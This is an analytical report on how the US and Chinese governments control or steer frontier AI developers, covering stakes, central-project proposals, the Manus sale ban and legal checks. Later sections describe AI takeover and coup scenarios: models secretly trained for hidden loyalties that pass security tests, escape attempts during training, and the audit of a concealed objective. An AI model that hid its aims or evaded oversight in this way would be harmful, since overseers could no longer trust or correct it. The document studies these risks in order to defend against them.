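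The idea has not led to a deal. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Later that month, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The company will own the fund, according to *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (The National, 2026), so the state gains no money or votes.

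The administration had stakes in 41 companies by early December, according to the Cato Institute, but had announced none in a frontier developer. Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia but had not yet raised the idea with the company. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are expected to examine the existing investments.

### Laboratories that the government owns and contractors run

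The government could also own the facility and hire a contractor to run it. The United States has developed its nuclear weapons this way since the Second World War. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, the government owned the site and decided what the laboratory worked on. The University of California employed the staff and managed the laboratory under a contract that began in 1943, and the government reimbursed its costs.

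This arrangement gives the state an advantage that it would lack after seizing an AI company. Officials who are dissatisfied with the contractor can replace it and keep the buildings, equipment and most of the staff. After a series of security and management failures at Los Alamos, they brought in new operators in 2006 and again in 2018, although the university was a partner in both. But the government still depends on the laboratory's scientists to tell it what is technically possible, just as it depends on an AI developer's engineers.

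Wartime conditions made the model easier to set up. The government was the only customer for an atomic bomb and paid for all the work. Many scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had first claim on scarce materials and used money that officials hid from Congress and even the vice-president, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The chemical company DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state for a one-dollar fee, had no bomb business of its own to protect.

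AI developers have commercial businesses of their own. They built their models with private money, own the weights, and sell to hundreds of millions of people. If OpenAI ran a government laboratory, it would have to decide whether its best researchers and ideas went to that laboratory or to its own next product. Many of those researchers are paid partly in shares, which a government salary would not easily replace.

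State ownership would be better suited to a narrower task, such as training military models. The government could build a data centre, hire a developer to train the models there and keep the weights, so that no supplier could later withdraw or restrict them. But the developer would probably make most new advances in its own laboratories, so the government would still have to negotiate for them.

### Soft nationalisation as a forecast

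Soft nationalisation began as a forecast. In the 2024 version, the US government would respond to security worries by adding controls one after another, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. Buying the companies would be extremely expensive, provoke lawsuits, and weaken the private competition that many policymakers credit for America's lead. Officials could get most of what they needed with less intrusive measures, from reporting rules to appointing executives.

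| Possible measure | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on training and safety tests | Ordered in 2023, rescinded in January 2025 |
| Testing before release | Voluntary, with a classified test of cyber skills |
| Approved lists of customers | Used for GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Restrictions on a released model | Two Anthropic models offline for up to 18 days, then restored |
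| Government approval of large training runs | Not introduced |
| Directors or executives chosen by the government | None at a frontier developer |

The forecast was right that the government would seek control without ownership. It was less accurate about steady escalation, since officials withdrew two of the strongest measures in the table. Security was not always the main motive either. In the California case, the judge found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures against it. The forecast is also hard to disprove because almost any new rule can count as a step towards control, so a fair test has to count withdrawn measures too.

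The Cairo Review made a more specific prediction in June 2026. It expects control to increase in stages:

1. **Visibility.** Developers report on their models, computing clusters and security, and the government tests new models.
2. **Conditional permission.** Officials gain a say over who may use the riskiest capabilities and whether a developer may release the weights.
3. **Operational integration.** Some development becomes classified, and the state gets priority access to computing power.
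4. **Formal nationalisation.** The government takes this step only if the earlier ones fail or a crisis occurs.

The essay names four events that could push Washington towards the later stages: a model with dangerous new capabilities, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on a model, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. It cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, and interprets this as contingency planning.

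Events have not followed these stages in order. Claude was running on classified networks, an early form of operational integration, well before the Commerce Department restricted any model's release. The Pentagon also responded to military dependence differently than predicted. When it found that it relied too heavily on Claude, it signed agreements with more suppliers, which reduced its need to take over any of them. Dependence makes nationalisation more likely only when no other company can do the work.

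### Proposals for one central project

Some proposals would go further and bring the most advanced AI development into a single project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks.

Belfield compares three ways to develop such systems: private companies, a project run by one country, and a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies. The table shows Belfield's rankings, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

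| Property | Companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race with rivals | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, offered as a contribution to an open debate. With equal weights, companies and a national project tie at 16 points, while the allied partnership scores 10. Someone who cared mainly about theft would still choose the national project.

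**Security** is the best argument for a central project. RAND, a research organisation, grades the protection of model weights from level 1 to level 5. When Belfield wrote, no company met level 3, and only levels 4 and 5 would protect against a determined state. Reaching those levels could require intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. A company that imposed these measures alone would lose staff to less strict competitors, so Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to adopt them unless the government requires and helps all of them to do so. Government control does not guarantee security, however, as the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project.

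A single project could also coordinate pauses. Developers have promised to stop if their models become too dangerous, but each fears that a less cautious competitor will continue. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that one project could set a single threshold for everyone. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should create one.

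Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, an engineer who saw a model try to break out of its training environment could stop the run by contacting one designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the decision to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the question would go to a board of technical experts within several more hours. The board could let training resume only after the technical team had presented a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system was safe enough.

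The board would also vote before and after the main training, before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems. Each approval would need a supermajority, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

If any engineer could stop a run, a saboteur could delay the project, but only briefly, because longer pauses need senior approval. A more serious problem is that researchers do not yet know how to make a full safety case for much more advanced models. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. The leaders of a project meant to beat China would probably be reluctant to pause. Nuclear custody is a discouraging precedent, because civilian control of the bombs eroded partly as speed came to seem more important.

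**Concentrated power** is the main danger of a national project. Whoever directed it would control the most capable AI in the country, and a president could abuse that control. Belfield argues that allies and companies would make secret misuse harder, because the project would have to share information with them and they could withdraw. Allies would have some leverage, since the Netherlands and Taiwan are home to companies that the chip industry cannot easily replace. But Belfield also expects the US government to make the final decisions and only inform or consult allies, and the main computers would be in the United States. After the American export order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, allies might want stronger guarantees before they paid for such a project.

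The **loss of competition** would affect the military directly. The Pentagon was able to replace Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI had their own models. If a central project replaced these companies at the frontier, the armed forces would again depend on one organisation, and a flaw in its model could spread to every system built on it. State ownership would free the military from a supplier's usage policy but would not make the model more reliable. Engineers who objected to the project would also have no comparable American employer to join.

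Belfield's preferred partnership is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs with the United States and a private company leads the work. The partnership would begin with a pilot and, if that succeeded, absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns. One reason for the partnership has also weakened since 2024, when it seemed possible that frontier computing clusters would become too expensive for private companies. The large technology companies are still paying for them.

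A central project could end the race between American developers, but China might see it as a military programme and speed up its own work. Belfield ranks a national project last for its effect on racing for that reason. An allied project might reassure Beijing more, because a plan that several governments had to know about would be harder to hide from it. That benefit is speculative, since China could equally see the alliance as an attempt to keep it permanently behind.

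Congress could get much of the security and coordination of a national project without merging the companies. It could require every frontier developer to meet the same security standard, with help from the intelligence agencies, and to stop at the same danger threshold. Like a national project, such a law would not resolve the race with China, but it would leave the government with several suppliers. A national project becomes easier to justify if companies cannot meet those standards separately, or if officials cannot verify that they have.

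## How China's party-state directs its AI firms

China's Communist Party could take over an AI developer more easily than Washington could, but it has less reason to, because the party and the government it runs already influence private companies through rules, money and party members on their staff. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and expects Beijing to consider a takeover only in exceptional cases, for example if a developer became indispensable and still resisted guidance on military or security work. Even then, the first steps would probably be stricter licences, closer party supervision and control over the firm's computing power.

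### Party organisations inside companies

Under the party's regulations, any workplace with at least three full party members, including a private firm, should form a branch. Company branches, often called cells, teach party policy, check that the firm follows regulations and watch for disloyalty. According to *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025), some also help the firm get state capital or try to influence its executives.

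Published figures conflict on how many private firms have a party cell. Von Carnap cites an official figure of 1.6 million cells in private companies in 2023 and puts average coverage across sectors above 90%. MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* (2020) instead uses an official survey of 3,973 private firms, in which 48.3% had a party organisation in 2018, up from 35.6% in 2012. Among the 500 largest private firms, the share was 92.4%.

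These percentages cannot all describe the same group of firms. The national census counted 15.61 million private firms at the end of 2018, according to Xinhua's *Number of Chinese private firms up 179% in five years* (2019). Even with one cell per firm, 1.6 million cells would cover only about 10% of them, and some firms have many cells (Alibaba alone had 200). If the survey's 48.3% applied to all the firms in the census, about 7.5 million would have a party organisation. But the party had only 5.18 million primary-level organisations of every kind at the end of 2023, including those in villages and government offices, according to Xinhua's *CPC releases report ahead of 103rd founding anniversary* (2024). Unless millions of small firms share a branch, the survey must have included too many large ones.

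The most likely explanation for the highest figures is that they leave out firms with too few party members. In the survey, 84% of the firms without a party organisation gave too few members as the reason. According to the party's latest statistics, summarised in udn's *中共穩居全球最大黨 黨員破1.01億年增百萬人*, firms have "basically" set up party bodies wherever they should, which could be true even if most small firms have none. A large AI developer almost certainly has a party cell, but a start-up with ten employees may not.

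It is much harder to find out whether the cells have anything like the power of party committees in the army. MacroPolo found it unclear how far party committees in private firms affect strategy or profits. Few of the people who run China's AI companies seem to be party members. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of company filings, uses a 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. Seven were party members, and only one of the seven was a chief executive.

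### Golden shares and model registration

Depending on the company, a Chinese golden share may let the state appoint a director, veto certain decisions or censor content. Von Carnap explains that a state fund usually holds the shares, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, exercises the rights. Confirmed cases include subsidiaries of the AI developers ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But the state uses the shares mainly to control what large internet platforms publish and what they do with data. Nobody has published evidence that officials have used one to direct a model's training.

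Registration affects AI developers more directly. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This requirement covers most chatbots. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market until it is satisfied with the chatbot's answers, whereas American developers submit models for testing voluntarily. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, so officials have less control over the most advanced systems before launch.

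After launch, regulators can summon a company to a formal interview and tell it what to change. Von Carnap counts 8,608 such interviews with internet companies in 2022 and 11,159 in 2024. Executives know that the consequences can be more severe. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view for three months after criticising regulators in a 2020 speech.

### Computing power and state customers

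Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, which American export controls have made scarce in China. Local governments subsidise it with vouchers that developers can spend at approved data centres. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) describes two of these schemes. In March 2025 Shenzhen gave more than 40 firms nearly 200 million yuan ($27 million) in vouchers for training, up to 10 million yuan each. Shanghai then offered 6 billion yuan in vouchers, which could cover a firm's entire cost of renting computing power. The eligible fields, such as robotics and AI for science, closely match the central leadership's priorities.

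The state does not appear to monopolise critical computing resources, although Nye and Sun describe it as doing so. By their own figures, Alibaba plans to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than 60 times the value of Shanghai's computing vouchers, and DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 advanced chips with its own money before the main American controls took effect. The vouchers probably have most influence over small firms that could not otherwise afford to train a model.

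Large firms have more to gain from the state as a customer. Nye and Sun attribute much of the demand for Alibaba's AI services to public bodies and state-affiliated companies. According to The Cairo Review, the government's latest five-year plan also covers the purchase and leasing of computing services, along with a national system to monitor and allocate computing power. If that system worked as planned, officials could prioritize one developer's work over another's without changing who owned either company.

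### The sale of Manus

The attempted sale of Butterfly Effect to the American company Meta is the clearest recent example of how Beijing stops AI technology and skilled people from leaving China. Butterfly Effect makes Manus, an AI agent, which is a program that can browse the web, write code and carry out other tasks with little supervision. The company is not a frontier AI developer, because Manus runs on other companies' models.

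Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a commentary by a Chinese lawyer, sets out the chronology. Engineers in Beijing developed the early version of Manus, and the founders set up a Singapore company around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm. By mid-2025 the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Song's *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (2026) reports that it also laid off most of its roughly 120 staff in China. On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta, for a price the press put at $2 billion or more.

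China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether Meta's purchase of the AI firm Manus complied with rules on exports, data and investment. NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) notes that the authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the review. On 27 April the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), announced in a single sentence that its investment-review office had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

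The agency had to treat the sale of a Singaporean company to an American one as foreign investment in China. It never published its reasoning, but the Chambers commentary reconstructs a plausible version:

1. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China.
2. Much of the early research on Manus took place in Beijing, under a company in which the founder still held 28% in early 2025.
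3. The product, technology and core team stayed largely the same when the company moved. The decision refers to the Manus "project" rather than to shares in any particular company.
4. Meta would gain control of that project, and the review rules cover foreign control of key technologies.

This reasoning makes it very difficult to escape Chinese jurisdiction by registering abroad, but it leaves unclear how much of a connection to China is too much. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it does not draw a clear boundary, although CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, defended it by saying that clear security boundaries reassure foreign investors. Investors have to guess which concerns mattered. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, suggests four likely ones: the export of technology, the transfer of data and talent, the apparent attempt to avoid regulation, and rivalry with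 the United States.

They also cannot appeal a security-review decision, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes it final, whereas Anthropic could challenge its exclusion in court. A company therefore has to bargain before the decision. Before the ban on the Manus deal, the parties discussed concessions, including the founders' departure, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*.

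Beijing had plenty of influence over Manus's founders and original Chinese investors, though it had no direct authority over Meta's managers in California. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that Meta had cut Manus off from its internal data systems by early June. Tencent, the investment firm ZhenFund and other earlier shareholders bought the company back. In August Manus told some users to back up their files because it would delete data created since the day of the sale. It resumed independent operations on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

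The order reversed the sale, but Meta's engineers kept what they had learned in the five months between the announcement and the separation. A ban before the sale closed would have protected the technology better.

An NDRC spokesman said the commission had never required Chinese technology firms to refuse foreign investment, Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. But regulators are making it harder to own a Chinese start-up through a company abroad. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes tighter rules on selling shares through offshore holding companies. The developer StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same.

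### Intelligence and mobilisation law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. An intelligence agency could cite this duty when asking a developer for a user's conversations or for help with a model. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation, with compensation for the owners. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the state could requisition data centres.

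These laws give Beijing power much closer to command than the Defense Production Act gives an American president, because a Chinese developer has little prospect of persuading a court to suspend a security agency's request. But the laws do not show how often the state uses that power, and under the secrecy rule outsiders would rarely learn of a request or of a company's attempts to delay or narrow it.

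### Who owns the developers

China's leading independent AI developers remain largely under their founders' control. WireScreen traced the shareholders of five of them through corporate filings as of 6 August 2026. The table shows the four with usable figures for the founders.

| Developer | Founders' position | Government holdings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% for Liang Wenfeng, who reportedly also controls the votes | 0.28% |
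| Moonshot | 51.8% for Yang Zhilin | 18.1% |
| MiniMax | 22.7% of shares for Yan Junjie, with extra voting rights that give him control | No figure |
| Zhipu | 30.2% for eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University |

No government body is among Moonshot's 13 direct shareholders, but WireScreen found 18 with indirect stakes by tracing the investors behind each fund. They range from the national pension fund, with 7.4%, to a district office, with 0.1%, and together hold 18.1%. This does not give the government a single 18.1% vote, because the stakes belong to separate bodies and the managers of those funds may decide how to vote.

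The government's tiny stake in DeepSeek may matter more than its size suggests. A national AI fund holds the stake, which is reportedly the only outside one with voting rights, because the commercial investors in the June 2026 funding round accepted non-voting shares. The fund could not outvote Liang, but its stake might give officials a formal way to question the company.

These filings are good evidence that the state does not secretly own the industry. Except for MiniMax's, however, they cover only the Chinese operating company, and many founders and foreign investors hold their shares through a parent company abroad. Ownership is also a poor guide to who can influence a business in China. Manus's founders and investors, for example, owned their company but could not sell it to Meta.

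### Do firms obey before anyone gives an order?

Nye and Sun argue that Chinese technology firms increasingly work out what the leadership wants and do it without being told, which they call "proactive alignment". Firms learned to do this from the penalties of 2020 to 2022. Officials halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. They also fined the ride-hailing firm Didi about 8 billion yuan after it went ahead with a New York listing. Under the obedience formula, a firm that remembers these cases expects punishment to be both likely and expensive, so officials rarely have to make threats.

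DeepSeek published its models under a permissive licence well before the government promised direct support for open-source AI in March 2026. It also gave the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon early access to a new model. Zhipu trained its models on Huawei chips and redesigned its software to suit them.

Each of these choices also made commercial sense. Free models attract developers, and Zhipu needed an alternative to American chips after the US Commerce Department restricted exports to it in January 2025. Nye and Sun claim that political alignment is now the firms' primary objective, ahead of profit, but their examples cannot establish this because every decision they cite served both.

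A better test would look for decisions where a firm's commercial interests conflict with the leadership's wishes. Suppose a developer could legally buy faster foreign chips for the same price, and no official had told it not to. If it and its competitors chose slower Chinese chips anyway, that would be strong evidence that they were anticipating what the leadership wanted. Researchers could also compare start-ups in Shenzhen, which offered vouchers, with similar ones in a city that did not, and check when each moved into the favoured fields. Firms anticipating the leadership would have moved before the money was available, while those following the money would have moved afterwards. Private instructions would complicate any such study, because a firm acting on an official's phone call appears to outsiders to be acting on its own initiative.

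The evidence that firms are getting better at anticipating what officials want is mixed. Regulators held about 30% more formal interviews in 2024 than in 2022, when better anticipation should have reduced the need for them. However, the count covers many kinds of internet company and may partly reflect a busier regulator. Manus is a clearer counterexample, since its founders and investors apparently believed that moving to Singapore would be enough. Such a public ban may make other founders more cautious, but that would be deterrence rather than anticipation.

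### Whether the developers work for the army

The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese AI developers have been deeply involved in the country's military industry. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read thousands of the Chinese army's procurement requests for an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They describe an army that is adopting AI widely. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises their findings, which include tests of AI for unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking, cyber defence and finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

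The disagreement is about what the documents show. The claims themselves are compatible, because an army can adopt AI without help from the companies that build the leading models. It can buy from state-owned arms manufacturers, or download DeepSeek's weights and have a contractor adapt them.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | What a unit wants to buy | Whether anyone delivered it, and whether it works |
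| Signed contract | Who sold what to whom | Whether troops use it |
| Tender that names DeepSeek | That a buyer wants that model | Whether DeepSeek knew or helped |
| Patent | What an institute has designed | Whether anyone has built it |

Most of the recent evidence belongs in the first row. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines requests from 2023 and 2024 and describes them as evidence of the army's priorities and ambitions, which is a more modest claim than adoption. An earlier CSET study used stronger evidence, 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun did not exist then.

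Tenders that mention DeepSeek bear more directly on the disputed point. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, published a report in October 2025 on the Chinese military and police's use of the model. According to Taipei Times (2025), Reuters reviewed procurement notices and patents and found that army affiliates wanted and used Huawei chips, but could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters' questions. The US government has taken a stronger position on some larger companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, but a listing is an official judgement and does not amount to public proof.

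On this evidence, the army clearly wants general-purpose AI and is experimenting with it, but there is little evidence that DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own staff work on weapons. This is only weakly reassuring, because a classified contract would not appear in public notices. Proof of deep involvement could be a contract signed by the developer, a version of its model trained for the army, or its engineers working at a military site.

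The army may not need any of these, because it can retrain an open Chinese model without asking the developer.

### What steering costs in talent and speed

The Cairo Review warns that state control could gradually become heavy enough to drive away talented people and discourage experiments. The case of Manus offers some support. Song argues that the company missed its best chance in the eight months after the Meta deal, while the large model developers built agents into their own products and open-source tools made agents easier to copy. But Manus had few technical advantages, so competitors might have caught up anyway.

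The effect on other founders could matter more. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the ban has had a chilling effect on them, and investors have warned that foreign backers may leave. China's AI industry owes much to foreign connections. Sixteen of the 52 leading figures on WireScreen's list had worked for Microsoft, most of them at its research lab in Beijing. Travel bans can keep founders in the country, but they may also discourage Chinese researchers in California from returning.

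State steering can also waste money. Nye and Sun cite warnings from state-affiliated theorists that firms may invest badly to win policy favour. A start-up that moves into robotics because vouchers are available may neglect work it does better.

The claim that heavy state steering slows AI developers is still mostly a prediction. DeepSeek and Moonshot became leading developers of open models under the present system. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models on cyber tasks in July 2026, but American chip restrictions could explain that gap as easily as Chinese politics. The two companies' success doesn't show that heavy steering is harmless either, because the state has so far left their founders in charge of research and products. Any loss of talent should be easier to measure, by counting how many Chinese founders who started companies after April 2026 did their first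 research abroad. The reasoning used against Manus would be much harder to apply there.

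## Limits on the state's own power to command

Contracts, export orders and share purchases help officials get what they want from a company, but they do not ensure that what the officials want is lawful. In the United States, that task falls to Congress, the courts, inspectors and the people who receive the orders, all of whom developed their methods for watching people rather than software.

### Statutes, money and inspectors

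Statutes are the strongest limit, because a president who defies Congress has little legal authority left. On military AI, however, Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The December 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, also requires officials to send Congress an unclassified notice whenever they waive the usual review of such a weapon. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the notice must state how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last, but that nobody has to tell Congress if the Pentagon later extends it.

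Congress can also refuse to fund the state's plans. In 2026 the administration tried to avoid part of this control by requesting $350 billion of its defence budget through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations* reports that the request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that appropriators in both chambers resisted and that the plan appeared to have failed by early December. Congress can use smaller sums as leverage too. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's draft defence bill restricts officials' travel until they meet objectives set by Congress.

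Congress's control of spending gives it less power over software than over troops. Soldiers need pay every month, but once the Pentagon has a model and the computers to run it, another million requests cost little. Congress would therefore do better to ban spending on a particular use than to cut the budget, provided someone could detect a breach.

Inspectors general and the Pentagon's testing office do most of the detection, and a president can weaken both. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. His latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate's draft bill would make the testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

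### How far courts defer on national security

American judges give the executive unusual freedom in military matters. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a security clearance, the Supreme Court said that courts are reluctant to intrude on military and national security decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The appeals court in Washington showed the same reluctance in April 2026, when it declined to manage the military's AI purchases during a war.

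How much judges defer depends on what they are reviewing. In 2010 the Washington court dismissed a lawsuit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed, because it would not second-guess the choice of target. But in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) the Supreme Court held that a US citizen whom the military held as an enemy fighter could contest his detention. A judge is therefore unlikely to examine why a model recommended striking a particular building abroad, and more likely to hear a claim from an American whose liberty is at stake. The Anthropic rulings roughly fit this pattern, since the company won against measures that reached far beyond defence purchasing and lost on an exclusion from Pentagon work.

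Secrecy can stop a case before a judge considers any of these limits. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a foreign surveillance programme. They lost because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly would. A protester whose name appeared on a list compiled by a classified model would have the same difficulty. Congress could reduce this difficulty by requiring agencies to keep records of such searches and to notify the people affected after a set period. Under the exception in *Egan*, judges who hesitate to create limits on the military themselves are more willing to enforce limits that Congress has written.

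### The argument that AI makes coups easier

If the other checks fail, an unlawful order still needs people to carry it out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to attack, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They have in mind future systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. Their argument runs as follows:

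1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally, or keep it illegally, needs the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials. Any of these people might refuse or raise the alarm.
2. AI systems could do the same jobs. A head of government or a general could replace people with machines that obey only that leader, and would then need very few human supporters.
3. The machines' loyalty could be secret. The head of an AI project could train a model to pass its security tests, behave normally for months and then act for its hidden master once the army relied on it. A model that helped to train its successors could pass the loyalty on.
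4. A few officials or executives might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. They could use it to plan, persuade, break into networks and develop weapons until nobody could stop them.

The second step is mainly a danger from governments, the third mainly from companies, and the fourth from either. State command over developers could therefore reduce one danger while increasing another. A government inspector inside a company might discover a hidden loyalty, but a president with full control of the company could order it to create one.

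The more people an illegal operation needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or report it. Suppose an operation needs 200 people, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses or reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If software reduces the number needed to five, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. These figures are invented, and people under the same pressure do not decide independently, so the real difference could be smaller. But the example suggests that AI could weaken this check long before it could replace a whole army. Extra copies of the model would add little protection, because they would tend to respond to the same order in the same way.

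### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the necessary technology does not exist. A coup requires physical control of streets and buildings, which a model in a data centre cannot provide, so an entirely automated coup is a remote prospect for now. The objection applies less to surveillance, planning and cyber operations, which are mostly office work and which armed forces are already automating.

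A plotter would also have to rely on models that developers can control only imperfectly. A model trained for absolute loyalty might fail at the decisive moment or pursue some aim of its own. That could deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would create the further danger of an AI takeover. A comment under the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a human coup attempt would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it.

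Losing human refusal would matter even if soldiers usually obey doubtful orders, because refusal is most valuable in extreme cases such as a coup. Sceptics can also object that refusal has never been very dependable. American forces, for example, carried out dozens of boat strikes that most expert commentators considered illegal. But those strikes looked like ordinary military missions, whereas an order to arrest members of Congress would seem plainly unlawful to most officers.

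Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument remains a forecast. It is useful for identifying decisions that would be hard to reverse later, such as letting one office direct all of a country's autonomous weapons.

### The proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose measures against each route to power.

| Route | Proposed safeguards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
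| Machines replace people who could refuse | Train models not to help with coups; let no one person direct enough military AI to stage one; buy from several suppliers | Someone has to decide which orders are illegitimate |
| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits of models and training data; strong security against tampering | Auditors may miss a hidden aim |
| Exclusive access | Share capabilities with several independent bodies; disclose what models can do and how developers use their computers | Wider access makes theft and misuse easier |

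*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four teams audited a model trained to pursue a concealed aim. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. The planted aim was fairly harmless, and a skilled plotter would hide a model's loyalty more carefully. Still, the result suggests that government inspectors need much more than a customer's access.

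Buying from several suppliers is the easiest of these measures, and the Pentagon is already doing it for other reasons. If one supplier's model had a hidden loyalty, the other suppliers' models might expose it or at least not share it. Having several suppliers protects much less against a president who controls all the models, because he could give them all the same order.

The danger of exclusive access also applies to plans for a single national AI project. The paper advises governments to centralise development only if necessary to reduce other risks, and to build protections against a coup into any central project from the start.

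### Who decides what a model refuses?

A model that obeys every order removes a check that human soldiers and officials used to provide. Training it to refuse certain orders on its maker's terms keeps a check, but gives control of it to a company that nobody elected. The company could also make the model obstruct a lawful policy that company managers disliked.

American policy in 2026, including the White House's June memorandum, strongly favours obedience. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises companies to train their military models to refuse to help with a coup. Under the Washington appeals court's ruling on Anthropic, a company that followed this advice would give the Pentagon a possible reason to exclude it. Officials would be unlikely to give a rule against coups as their public reason, but they could object to the principle that a supplier may decide what its model refuses.

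In a better arrangement, Congress could define a few prohibited uses, developers could train their models to refuse them, and independent inspectors could test the result. Suppose a law barred government models from matching purchased location records to the names of more than 100 Americans without a court order. The software could require the order's number before running the search and record who entered it. A judge would then decide whether the search went ahead, so neither the company nor the official who wanted it could decide alone.

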